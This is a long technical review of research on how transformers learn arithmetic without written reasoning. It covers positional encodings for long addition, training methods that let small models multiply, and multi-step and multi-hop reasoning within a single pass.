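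| Token | 3 | 5 | 6 | + | 9 | 4 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Abacus embeddings use a learned vector for each position, so they are a form of absolute encoding and have the same weakness with untrained positions. To avoid this, McLeish and colleagues start the numbering at a random value from 1 to 100 during training. A 20-digit number that starts at 100 runs to position 119, so vectors up to that position get trained even though no training number is longer than 20 digits. In testing, the numbering always starts at 1.

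Position coupling, the method Cho and colleagues developed at about the same time, also gives matching digits the same position. They leave the two numbers in their ordinary order and reverse only the answer. They also pad the shorter number with zeros and give the answer one extra digit. If the numbering starts at 6, the same sum becomes:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
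|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The model has just written the 0 at position 7 and must now write the hundreds digit. It has to add 6 and 0, which are both at position 6. To find the carry, it needs the tens digits 5 and 4 and the 0 it has just written, which are all at position 7.

The digits to add next are always one position below the last digit written, and the digits that determine the carry are at the same position as that digit. With this encoding, these distances stay fixed instead of growing with the length of the numbers.

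Cho and colleagues looked for these steps in a trained one-layer model with two attention heads, parts of the layer that each compute their own scores. One head attended mainly to the two digits being added, and the other mainly to the three digits that determine the carry.

### How far Abacus embeddings reached

McLeish and colleagues trained 16-layer models from scratch on 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. Each model trained for 24 hours on one graphics card. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right, and they averaged the main results over three models.

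On numbers longer than 20 digits but no longer than 100, ordinary transformers with Abacus embeddings got 92.9% of sums right. Models with FIRE or no positional encoding did worse in the same setup. Accuracy rose to 99.1% with two changes to the architecture:

- input injection, which feeds the embedded input into every layer again;
- looping, which runs the same layers more than once in each pass.

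The best models ran eight layers twice, which gives the same 16 steps as 16 separate layers, with about half as many parameters (64 million instead of 122 million). Looping can make a pass deeper, but here the depth was the same, so the gain came from reusing the same layers.

Looping also helped models without Abacus embeddings. Among FIRE and NoPE models trained on numbers of up to 40 digits, the looped versions did best on longer numbers, with about a tenth of the parameters. The 99.1% combines several improvements, so the 92.9% is the better measure of what Abacus embeddings achieve with an ordinary architecture.

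The range of random starting positions limited how long the numbers could be. When McLeish and colleagues tried maximum starting values of 25, 50, 75 and 100, a larger maximum let the models add longer numbers. With a maximum of 101, five looped models each got at least 95% of sums right at every length up to 120 digits. When the range was extended much further, the models struggled with the highest positions, which rarely come up in training.

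A separate task tested matching without carrying. The model read two strings of zeros and ones, with only one 1 across both, and had to write a string as long as the longer one with the 1 in the correct position. Abacus embeddings again worked at greater lengths than FIRE or no encoding. This supports the view that matching digits is a large part of what makes long addition hard. But accuracy was lower than on addition, mostly because the models wrote one zero too many or too few. McLeish and colleagues suspect that writing the same token many times in a row itself causes errors.

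### How far position coupling reached

Cho and colleagues got their main results from much smaller models, with a single layer and four attention heads. They trained them on one million sums and counted a length as solved if the median model got more than 95% of sums right. The table shows how the longest solved length depended on the training data:

| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers solved |
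|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 200 digits |
| 40 digits | 200 digits |

The last two rows are equal because these models could take at most 200 digits. In a separate experiment, a one-layer model trained on numbers of up to 160 digits did well on numbers of up to 500 digits.

Cho and colleagues never trained the models on long sums, but from each training run they kept the version with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums. Choosing by short sums alone might produce a less accurate model.

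The alternatives failed at much shorter lengths. Neither NoPE nor absolute positions with a random start generalized well from 30 digits to longer numbers. Index hints worked up to about 50 digits and failed completely at 70 or more.

Models with one to five layers performed about equally well, and six-layer models did slightly worse. Cho and colleagues suggest that deeper models learn shortcuts that work only at the lengths they were trained on.

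Another experiment combined coupling with rotary encoding in 12-layer models trained on numbers of up to 40 digits. With ordinary rotary encoding, accuracy collapsed as soon as numbers exceeded 40 digits. When the rotations used the coupled positions, the models generalized much better, up to 100 digits. This version also scaled the angles by a random factor during training, so the improvement may not come from coupling alone.

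### Separating the encoding from the other changes

Both methods changed more than the positional encoding:

| | Abacus embeddings | Position coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers in the problem | Lowest digit first | Highest digit first |
| Answer | Lowest digit first | Lowest digit first |
| Padding with zeros | No | Yes |
| Repeated layers | Only in some models | No |
| Layers in the main models | 16 | 1 |

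Neither method's main results use answers with the highest digit first, so they don't show how well a model could add long numbers in that order. Cho and colleagues did test other formats, and found that one-layer models were nearly perfect on long numbers only when the sums were padded with zeros and either the answer or all the numbers were reversed. With no reversal, these models made some mistakes even at the lengths they had trained on. Six-layer models did better than one-layer models on numbers that were neither padded nor reversed.

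Matching the digits is not enough for a small model that still has to look ahead for carries.

But reversal without a suitable encoding isn't enough either. McLeish and colleagues gave their FIRE and NoPE models the same reversed numbers, and Cho and colleagues reversed the answers for the encodings they compared with coupling. All of these models did worse on long sums than the models with suitable encodings.

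### What one layer can do in theory

Cho and colleagues prove that position coupling lets a transformer with one layer and two attention heads add very long numbers. If each token's vector has *d* entries, with *d* at least 21, the numbers can have up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2

digits. With 41 entries, that is 4,094 digits. With 512, the width of their main models, the limit is far beyond any number a person could write down.

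The theorem requires the answer to have its lowest digit first, the numbers to be padded to equal length, and special tokens to mark the beginning and end. The proof leaves out the normalization layers that real transformers contain. It constructs suitable weights by hand, so it shows that such a model exists but not that training will find it; the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

One layer is enough here because, with the lowest digit first, no pass has to follow a chain of carries.

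### Nine encodings on the same tasks

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson ran a broader test of encodings in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026). They trained models of three sizes with nine positional encodings, including NoPE, rotary encoding, ALiBi and T5's relative bias. They trained the models on inputs of up to size 32 and tested them on inputs of up to size 256.

No position encoding was best on every task. Fixed sinusoidal absolute encodings worked for looking up a symbol by its numbered position, but only within a range covered in training. Relative encodings worked for finding the symbol that followed the last occurrence of another symbol. On brackets nested to any depth, the only set of models that reached size 256 used NoPE.

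None of the nine encodings solved binary addition at longer lengths. In a separate experiment, four-layer models with rotary encoding learned to add only short binary numbers, even when they were trained and tested on the same length. More training data kept improving the results, which varied widely between models that differed only in their random seed. Altabaa and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had trouble learning addition, not that transformers can't represent it.

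These results fit the 2024 experiments better than they seem to. The nine encodings did not include Abacus embeddings or position coupling, both of which Altabaa and colleagues cite as successes. In the length test, their models trained on 8,192 examples, compared with a million or more in the 2024 work. Their main addition results also use the ordinary order, with the highest digit first.

### Is positional encoding needed?

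A model may fail on a longer input because the input contains new positions or because the relevant tokens are a new distance apart. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) separated these two causes by fixing the text length at 256 tokens and varying only the distance. Eight-layer models had to copy ten tokens after a delay. The delay was 15 to 25 tokens in training and could be shorter or longer in testing.

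All the models did well at delays they had trained on. At other delays, NoPE did best and rotary encoding did worst. The models had seen texts of this length throughout training, so unfamiliar rotations can't explain rotary encoding's poor results. Rotary encoding seems to tie what a model learns closely to the distances in its training data. This is a problem for addition because every new length introduces new distances.

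Nevermann and Gros conclude that the role of positional encoding should be re-examined, but their results don't show that models can do without it. Small models without positional encoding (NoPE) did poorly even on delays seen in training, while those with ALiBi or rotary encoding were more stable. The main figures come from the best of five runs, though the runs differed little. The tasks also involve only copying, and in Cho and colleagues' experiments on addition, NoPE did not generalize well.

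### Predicting generalization from the encoding

Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, try to predict whether an encoding will generalize before anyone trains a transformer. They study one attention head that uses only positions and ignores what the tokens are. The method has three steps:

1. Fit the head's scores so that at a short length it attends to the right position each time.
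2. Apply the same scoring rule to a longer input.
3. Count the share of new positions at which the head still attends most strongly to the right place.

They call this share α. Rotary encoding has an α of 1 for attending to the previous token and an α of 0 for copying the first half of a text into the second half, because the distance to the token to copy grows with the text's length.

They prove a general version of this for relative encodings, under a technical condition on the scores. A relative encoding generalizes to longer inputs only if the required distance is the same at nearly all positions far into the text and the encoding can make attention peak at that distance. ALiBi fails the second requirement when the target is the previous token, because its penalty changes steadily with distance, so attention can peak only at one end of the text. Across 2,625 measurements on trained models,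 α perfectly separated the encoding-task combinations that generalized from those that did not.

Han and colleagues say this theorem does not cover addition, because the right token can depend on what the tokens are. For example, a model could use the plus and equals signs as landmarks. They also found that α predicts no better than the rules of thumb researchers already use, so it is useful for explaining those rules.

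Still, the theory suggests why ordinary relative encodings struggle with long sums and coupling helps, although nobody has proved this explanation for addition. The distance between matching digits grows with the length of the numbers, as in the copying task, and coupled positions make it constant.

### What failure at a new length means

The one-layer models with position coupling added 200-digit numbers without any written reasoning, using one pass for each digit of the answer. Models with other encodings failed on much shorter sums. Their failure showed that they could not apply what they had learned to longer numbers, not that long addition needs written steps, since the models with position coupling did the same task without them.

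The same caution applies to deployed models. If a model adds eight-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps but fails at 25 digits, it may be matching digits incorrectly because its training data contained few numbers that long. A later model with more long sums in its training data, or a different encoding, might succeed, still without writing intermediate steps.

The experiments don't show that deployed models can already do this. McLeish and colleagues did not train on ordinary language, and they note that a full version of their method would need every number to be reversed and split into single-digit tokens. Most current models use rotary encoding and write the highest digit first, so they have both the matching problem and the carry problem.

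Sums without carries help distinguish errors in matching digits from errors in lookahead. In 31402413 + 24130251 = 55532664, every column adds up to less than 10, so the model only has to match the digits and add each pair. If accuracy on such sums falls as the numbers get longer, the problem is probably matching. If accuracy stays high on these sums but drops on sums of the same length with long chains of carries, the problem is lookahead. The digits should vary, because long runs of one digit can cause counting mistakes. If the model uses three-digit tokens, the numbers should have commas to keep the groups aligned. Otherwise, errors caused by a poor split could be mistaken for errors caused by length.

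## Telling what a model cannot compute from what training failed to teach

When a model answers incorrectly without writing out its reasoning, it may have too few layers for the calculation, or it may have enough but never have learned to use them. Multiplying long numbers is a good test case because some models fail at it almost completely, while others with the same design get nearly every answer right.

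### Why the middle digits are the hardest

Multiplication works like addition, except that each column holds a sum of digit products. Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0. Column k then adds up to

tₖ = the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

The carry into the column is cₖ, with c₀ = 0, and the rest is the same as in addition:

sₖ = (tₖ + cₖ) mod 10, and cₖ₊₁ = ⌊(tₖ + cₖ) / 10⌋

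For 457 × 346 = 158,122, this gives:

| Column | Digit products | Sum | Carry in | Column total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Tens | 5×6, 7×4 | 58 | 4 | 62 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 4×6, 5×4, 7×3 | 65 | 6 | 71 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4×4, 5×3 | 31 | 7 | 38 | 8 |
| Ten thousands | 4×3 | 12 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| Hundred thousands | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hundreds column has the most products, and the carry into it depends on the three products to its right, so the hundreds digit depends on all six input digits. When both numbers have four digits, the columns hold 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 products, and the highest digit of the answer is just a carry.

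In principle the highest digits depend on every product too, but they are easy to estimate. Since 450 × 340 is 153,000 and 460 × 350 is 161,000, the answer to 457 × 346 must start with 1. The units digit needs only one product. Neither shortcut works for the middle digits.

*Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in one-layer models tested on products of two five-digit numbers. When the models wrote the highest digit first, they got the first digit right 91% of the time and the last digit every time, but the middle digits about 10% of the time, which is chance. When the second number had a form like 70003, the two rows of the long multiplication overlapped in only two columns. Accuracy was 29% and 40% on the digits in those columns and at least 85% on all the others.

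Writing the lowest digit first helps less in multiplication than in addition, because carries can be much larger than 1. In 9999 × 9999, one column carries 35 into the next. Even if a model adds up the previous column's products again, it can work out only the last digit of the carry into that column from the digit it wrote there, since carries of 5, 15, 25 and 35 would all produce the same written digit.

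### The same model at under 1% and at 100%

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on 80,800 examples of multiplying two four-digit numbers. The models had two layers with four attention heads each. Both the problems and the answers were written with the least significant digit first.

A model given standard training, on only problems and answers, got less than 1% of new multiplication problems right. A model of the same size got 100% right after implicit chain-of-thought training, which used written steps and gradually removed them.

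After training, both models read the problem and wrote the answer one digit per pass, with no steps in between. Two layers are therefore enough for this task, and the first model failed because of how it was trained. A 12-layer model with standard training also got only about 1% right.

### Removing the written steps a few at a time

The training method comes from Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They illustrate it with 12 × 34, which becomes 21 × 43 with the lowest digits first. The written steps are the two partial products, 48 and 360, also reversed. Training then goes through these stages:

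| Stage | Written steps in the training example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

At stage 0, the model learns to write out all the steps and then the answer. At each later stage, it can no longer read one of the tokens it used to write, so it has to do that part of the work in its layers. Every stage is a small change from something the model can already do.

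For four-digit numbers, Bai and colleagues also included running sums in the steps. For 8331 × 5015, the model at first learned to write out 41,655, 83,310, their sum, 124,965, and so on. They removed eight tokens of these steps after each pass through the training data, and training took 13 passes.

Deng and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, a pretrained 12-layer model, and 808,000 examples for each length. These are the shares of products it got right without written steps:

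| Digits in each number | Standard training | Implicit chain-of-thought training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% |

The method is fragile. Removing 16 tokens at a time instead of eight made training fail on seven-digit numbers. On nine-digit numbers, two runs differed only in their random seed, yet one succeeded and the other failed. Removing steps from the end instead of the beginning worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the model can spread the early steps over all the positions of the problem, while the last steps have to fit into the few positions just before the answer.

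With 11-digit numbers, the model could not internalize all the steps, but it still got more than 70% right when it wrote out some of them. On the GSM8K word problems, the method raised Mistral 7B's accuracy without written steps from 38% to 51%, compared with 68% with them.

### How the successful model stores and retrieves products

Bai and colleagues then examined the two-layer model that had learned to multiply. In its first layer, each attention head attends to only two digits at a time, one from each number. It does this at many positions, including those where the model is still reading the second number, and each result stays in the vector at its position. When the model writes an answer digit, the heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit.

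The hundreds digit, for example, depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus a carry computed from the products in the tens and units columns. At the position of b₂, one first-layer head attends to a₁ and b₁, and another attends to a₀ and b₂. The second layer reads both pairs from that position. It reads a₂ and b₀ from the position of b₀, and the pairs for the tens column from the position of the units digit the model has already written.

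Each head in the first layer outputs a weighted average of two vectors, one for each digit being multiplied. The layer doesn't store the product as a number, but the average identifies the pair of digits, which is enough information to work out the product.

Two tests showed the difference between the models. In the first, Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the problem at a time and measured how the model's scores for each answer digit changed. In the successful model, the scores for each answer digit changed with the problem digits it should depend on. In the other model, the scores for the middle answer digits did not change as they should when the lower digits of the problem changed. In the second test, probes recovered the column totals much more accurately from the successful model.

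### Where standard training gets stuck

The model with standard training learned the units, the tens and the highest digit almost immediately, and later the hundreds. It never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions. Once it had learned the others, all the feedback from training came from errors on these four, but their loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had settled on a solution that no small change could improve, even though a much better one existed.

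If this is right, feedback on the missing quantity should be enough to get training moving again. They tested this by attaching a small extra output to two attention heads in the second layer. At each answer digit, the output had to predict the column total, tₖ + cₖ, which they call the running sum. In 457 × 346, the targets would be 42, 62, 71, 38, 15 and 1. The total loss became

L = L_answer + λ × L_totals

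where L_answer is the usual loss on the answer tokens, L_totals is the average squared error of the predicted totals, and λ sets how much the second part counts.

With this auxiliary loss, the two-layer model got 99% of products right. It was given no written steps, even in training, and its answer did not include the predicted totals. It learned the outer digits before the inner ones, and its attention formed a similar pattern of storing and retrieving pairs.

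This result is strong evidence because the number of layers, the format and the number of passes all stayed the same. But the fix requires knowing in advance which intermediate values matter, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't simply be applied to a task whose method nobody has worked out.

### The larger model that reached 95%

Standard training doesn't always fail this badly. Bai and colleagues cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% on four-digit multiplication after fine-tuning, compared with 1% for their own model. They present the 95% result as a sign that scale does not solve the problem, since accuracy levelled off below 100%, but it is much closer to success than to 1%.

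*GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents the model, MathGLM. Deng and colleagues list its scores when it answers without writing out steps. On four-digit numbers, versions with 100 million, 500 million and 2 billion parameters got 80%, 90% and 95% right. On five-digit numbers, they got 56%, 60% and 90%.

MathGLM had advantages other than size. In *Math is hard*, the cognitive scientist Marcus reports that its training set had 50 million records, about 600 times as many as Bai and colleagues used, although it covered many kinds of arithmetic. The set also mixed shorter and longer numbers.

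A University of Chicago news article about Bai and colleagues' work says that a model with standard training stays trapped no matter how long it trains or how large it is. MathGLM is a counterexample, at least for products of this size.

### Products of up to 15 digits

Two years before Bai and colleagues' paper, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues trained a transformer to multiply much longer numbers without written steps or an auxiliary loss (*Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, 2023). Their 12-layer model used the GPT-2 Small design, started from random weights, and trained on 300,000 products for 300 epochs.

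They changed the format in two ways. They padded the numbers with zeros to a fixed length, so that each place value always stood at the same position, and they reversed the product. In this format, 73866 × 1001 = 73939866 becomes 73866 × 01001 = 6689393700. The table shows accuracy for models trained on numbers of up to five digits:

| Format | Two four-digit numbers | Two five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
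| Ordinary | 8% | 1% |
| Reversed product | 28% | 2% |
| Padding | 73% | 59% |
| Padding and reversed product | 100% | 100% |

Padding helped more than reversal, and only the combination reached 100% accuracy. When trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, the model was nearly perfect up to 12 digits and got 84% right when both numbers had 15.

### How both results can hold

Neither the format nor the number of layers can explain why Shen and colleagues succeeded where Bai and colleagues' standard training failed. Bai and colleagues' numbers all had four digits and their answers all had eight, with the lowest digit first, so their format already had the benefits of padding and reversal. Their 12-layer model failed as well.

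The most likely explanation is that Shen and colleagues included easy examples. They drew the length of each number at random, with every length equally likely, so one-digit numbers made up a fifth of the numbers when the maximum was five digits and a fifteenth when it was 15. Bai and colleagues followed Deng and colleagues' setup, in which every number has the full length.

An experiment in Shen and colleagues' appendix supports this. They kept the padding and the reversed product, trained on numbers of up to ten digits, and varied only how often one-digit numbers came up:

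| Share of numbers with one digit | Two four-digit numbers | Two seven-digit numbers | Two ten-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| About 4% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| About 2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without one-digit numbers in its training data, a model with the same layers and format went from perfect to useless on four-digit products. Multiplying by a one-digit number puts only one product in each column, so the model can learn digit products and carries before it has to add several products together.

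Qiu and colleagues found the same effect in 2024 experiments on five-digit numbers. A deeper model that wrote the lowest digit first got 8.7% right, and adding more easy examples to its training raised this to 99.9%. But too many easy examples lowered accuracy, because the model saw too few hard ones. One-digit numbers are not always essential. In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024), a small GPT-style model trained on a mix of two-, three- and four-digit products got 80.5% of the four-digit ones right.

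The two main studies also differ in number of examples and length of training, and neither used the other's data. More full-length examples probably help somewhat, since GPT-2 Small reached 29% with ten times as many as Bai and colleagues used, though it was also pretrained.

Shen and colleagues' model got all five-digit products right when trained on up to 15 digits, but only 2% right when trained on up to 20 digits with everything else the same. The longer range can't have made five-digit multiplication impossible for a 12-layer model, so this failure must also come from training.

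The model that Satariyan and colleagues trained to multiply with spaces between the digits also learned the middle digits last. It wrote the highest digit first, so reversal isn't necessary either. But each space adds a pass, and they did not test whether the spaces help by making the task easier to learn or by giving the model more computation.

### When the number of layers does matter

Not every failure comes from training. Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of layers, and accuracy on five-digit multiplication rose steadily:

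| Layers | Highest digit first | Lowest digit first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 79.1% | 99.9% |

Models with one layer failed in both orders. The models that wrote the highest digit first needed more layers, as expected if they have to work out all the carries before writing anything.

Even these figures are not hard limits. Two layers got only 33.6% of the products right here, but better training might raise that, since Bai and colleagues' two-layer model got all of its products right with numbers just one digit shorter.

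A follow-up paper, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), compared extra layers with written steps. With the highest digit first, writing out the steps raised a one-layer model's accuracy from 0% to 80.2%, and a deeper model reached 79.1% without them. For this task, layers and written steps could partly replace each other. In long division, reversing the answer cut the deeper model's accuracy from 65.1% to 30.1%, because division starts with the highest digit.

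### Is the long-range dependency a mirage?

Bai and colleagues blame the failure on long-range dependencies, in which a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that these dependencies come from how researchers lay out the problem and which architecture they use. In long multiplication on paper, each step uses only neighbouring digits.

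Wei calls such a dependency a mirage if another layout and architecture remove it and the rule also becomes simpler and works on longer inputs. To show that multiplication meets this test, Wei writes the numbers in binary and arranges them in a grid, where the cell in row i and column j holds aᵢ × bⱼ. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column, which adds them up and passes carries to the next row. Each cell depends only on its immediate neighbours. For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, the grid produces 35 in six steps.

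A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six bits. It then correctly multiplied every pair tested, including numbers up to 4,096 bits long (more than 1,200 decimal digits).

The network is a neural cellular automaton, not a transformer. It repeatedly applies one small local rule to every cell of a grid. The number of steps isn't fixed like a transformer's layers but slightly exceeds the number of bits, with 4,106 steps for the 4,096-bit products. Its input already contains all the digit products, and it trained on single steps of the correct procedure instead of on problems and answers. Wei tested only binary numbers and expects decimal ones to need a more elaborate encoding.

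Transformers did not benefit from the grid in the same way. Wei's small transformers learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on grids larger than those in training. This experiment tested whether they could repeat a step reliably, so it doesn't show whether a transformer can write a product directly.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a long-range dependency. Changing the units digit can change every digit of the answer in any layout. For example, 3333 × 3 is 9,999, but 3334 × 3 is 10,002. In Wei's grid, that influence still crosses the whole number, but it moves one cell at a time, and Wei does not count this as long-range. The grid takes more steps so that each one covers a short distance. A transformer answering without writing out intermediate steps has a fixed number of layers for each digit, so it can't add steps per digit as the numbers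 grow.

Wei's argument is still a useful warning against assuming that a difficulty is inherent in the task before trying other formats. Wei also accepts that transformers have enough capacity to multiply numbers of a fixed length, which agrees with what Bai and colleagues and Shen and colleagues found.

### What to conclude when a model fails

A single success shows that a design can do a task without writing out intermediate steps. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the same layers might have succeeded with a different mix of training examples, a different format or an extra loss term.

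The pattern of errors is often not enough to tell whether a model can't compute the answer or training failed to teach it how. Qiu and colleagues' one-layer models got the outer digits right and the middle ones wrong, but so did Bai and colleagues' two-layer model, which had enough layers for the task. With an open model, a better test is to retrain it with easy examples mixed in, or with written steps that are gradually removed. If it still fails after several such attempts, and adding layers helps, then too few layers is the more likely cause.

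Users of a closed model usually can't run this test, so a failure is evidence only about that version. For example, GPT-5 scored low on long multiplication with minimal reasoning, but Kreitner and colleagues' six-layer model got nearly all such products right without written steps. GPT-5's score therefore doesn't show that the task requires written steps, or that GPT-5's successors will need them.

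Developers also have a reason to train models to stop writing out intermediate steps. On nine-digit multiplication, Deng and colleagues' model answered about 11 times faster without them and was almost as accurate. The researchers acknowledge that people can then no longer read the steps, but suggest that probes might recover some of them.

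## Checking problems that chain several facts or steps

Many problems use the result of one step as the input to the next. In "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", the model has to find that B is 5 before it can find that A is 6. The same applies to questions that join two facts. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) includes a question about which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Researchers call each look-up a "hop" and joining the steps "composition".

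If the answer is a single token, both steps have to fit into one pass, so the first result must appear early enough for later layers to do the second step. Facts add a further difficulty because a model stores them in the weights of its layers, and an ordinary transformer runs each layer only once per pass. If the 86 appears at layer 20 but the model looks up elements at layer 15, it can't use the second fact in that pass, even though it has stored both.

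### Setting up a problem and calculating it

To solve a word problem, a model has to turn the story into an expression and then calculate its value. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao et al., 2025) tested the two skills separately on GSM8K. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The table shows how much written reasoning raised accuracy on each version of the task, averaged over Llama 3 8B and three Qwen2.5 models (7 to 32 billion parameters).

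| Task | Correct answer | Gain from written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the word problem | 10 | 62.8 points |
| Calculate 12 × (50/60) | 10 | 58.7 points |
| Write the expression with numbers | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 points |
| Write it with letters for the numbers | x × (y/60) | 6.7 points |

Without written reasoning, the models were better at writing the expression than at calculating its value, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that calculation is the bottleneck. But the models also often set up the problem incorrectly. Llama 3 8B wrote the right expression with letters 45.7% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so 76.8% of the time.

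The comparison slightly favours the expressions, which take more tokens than a short number and so give the model more passes.

The result also depends on how many operations a problem needs. On SVAMP, a set of word problems with one operation each, even Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters calculated well, often better than they wrote the expressions. So the models' weakness on GSM8K is mainly doing several operations in a row.

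Cheng and colleagues then traced simple addition problems through Llama 3 8B, looking at the last position before the answer. The operation, such as plus or minus, arrives there at about layers 13 and 14, and the numbers at layers 15 and 16. The calculation starts at about layer 18. They call this sequence abstract-then-compute.

To test this, they copied the vector at that position from a problem that meant 5 + 3 into a run on a problem that meant 11 − 7. At layer 14, the copy made the answer 18 more likely, which is 11 + 7, so the vector had carried over the plus but not the numbers. At layer 18, it carried over the finished answer, 8. Vectors from problems with letters also worked, and one from a problem that meant x − y could make the model answer 5 + 3 with 2.

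Qwen2.5 7B and 14B went through the same stages at higher layers. But most of this evidence comes from problems with a single operation, because Llama 3 8B got only 16.5% of the two-operation word problems right.

### Three numbers added in one token

Llama 3 8B does much better on bare sums. In *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025), it correctly answered 99.4% of sums of three numbers up to 100, where each answer was a single token.

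A person might solve 42 + 20 + 15 by adding 42 and 20, then adding 15 to the 62. A transformer could do the same by computing 62 at the position of the 20 and using it in later layers. Mamidanna and colleagues blocked this step in Llama to check whether the model needs it.

For the first 15 layers, the researchers replaced the vector at each position with an average over many other sums that had the same token there. In a sum of 42, 20 and 15, the vector for 42 could still show that it was the first of three numbers, but it held no information about the 20 or the 15. After that, they let only the last position read from the others, and only in layers 15 and 16 (counting from 0). This reduced model solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model had solved. When they kept the numbers apart for one more layer, it failed.

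So Llama doesn't need to store 62 anywhere. The last position can collect all three numbers within two layers and combine them in the remaining layers. Only a few attention heads collect the numbers, including one head for each. After Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of the 64 heads in those two layers, accuracy was still 95.5%.

A sum of three numbers is therefore a weak test of chaining, because a model can add the numbers all at once. Subtraction makes this harder. Llama 3 8B scored only 29.6% on problems of the form A − B + C, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 97.7%. The two models are the same size, so the gap is probably due to training.

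The cut-down model also failed almost completely on word problems and Python code, where the full model was over 99% accurate on single additions and subtractions. In such text, the early layers apparently have to connect the words before information about the numbers can move between tokens, which fits the set-up stage Cheng and colleagues found.

### The order of the equations

Some chains are harder to reduce to one sum. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on chains such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. The models had to give the value of the last variable without writing out any steps. All results were remainders after division by 23, which kept each number to one token. The training problems had one to five steps, and the test excluded any problem whose early steps had appeared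 together in training.

One model trained only on equations in the order a person would solve them, and another trained on shuffled equations. The table shows their accuracy on problems with the equations in order.

| Steps | Trained in order | Trained on shuffled equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 57% |
| 5 | 100% | 43% |
| 6 | 99% | 23% |

The first model got nearly 90% of seven-step problems right, although they were two steps longer than those it had trained on. It worked step by step, with each result appearing at the end of its equation and the next equation using it at a higher layer. Each equation took six tokens, and when Lin and colleagues limited attention to six tokens, the model could no longer solve the problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once attention reached back to the previous result.

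The order of equations in a problem affects the computation differently from the order of digits in an answer. Each digit the model writes gives the next step a new pass, but the equations in a problem don't. When they are in order, the model doesn't have to search for the variable it needs, because that variable always comes from the equation just before. Each step must still happen in a later layer than the previous one.

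The model trained on shuffled equations had learned a shortcut. In the example above, it can ignore the variables and add and subtract the numbers in any order: 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. The shortcut fails if the second equation is b = 3 − a, because the minus sign then applies to the whole value of a, and the right answer is 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1.

On five-step problems with the equations in order, this model got 92% right when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 4% when two did. Changing the order of the equations in the test affected accuracy much less.

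Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in large models from 2024. They asked for direct answers to three-step problems and left out any reply that showed working. These are the results when the problems were about numbers of apples:

| Model | Order of the statements | No variable subtracted | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Forward | 94% | 47% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | Reversed | 93% | 33% | 21% |
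| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Forward | 98% | 79% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reversed | 91% | 67% | 5% |

Order affected performance somewhat, most of all for Claude on the hardest problems, but subtracting a variable hurt performance more. GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems where it could chain the numbers than on three-step problems with two subtracted variables, so the number of steps alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

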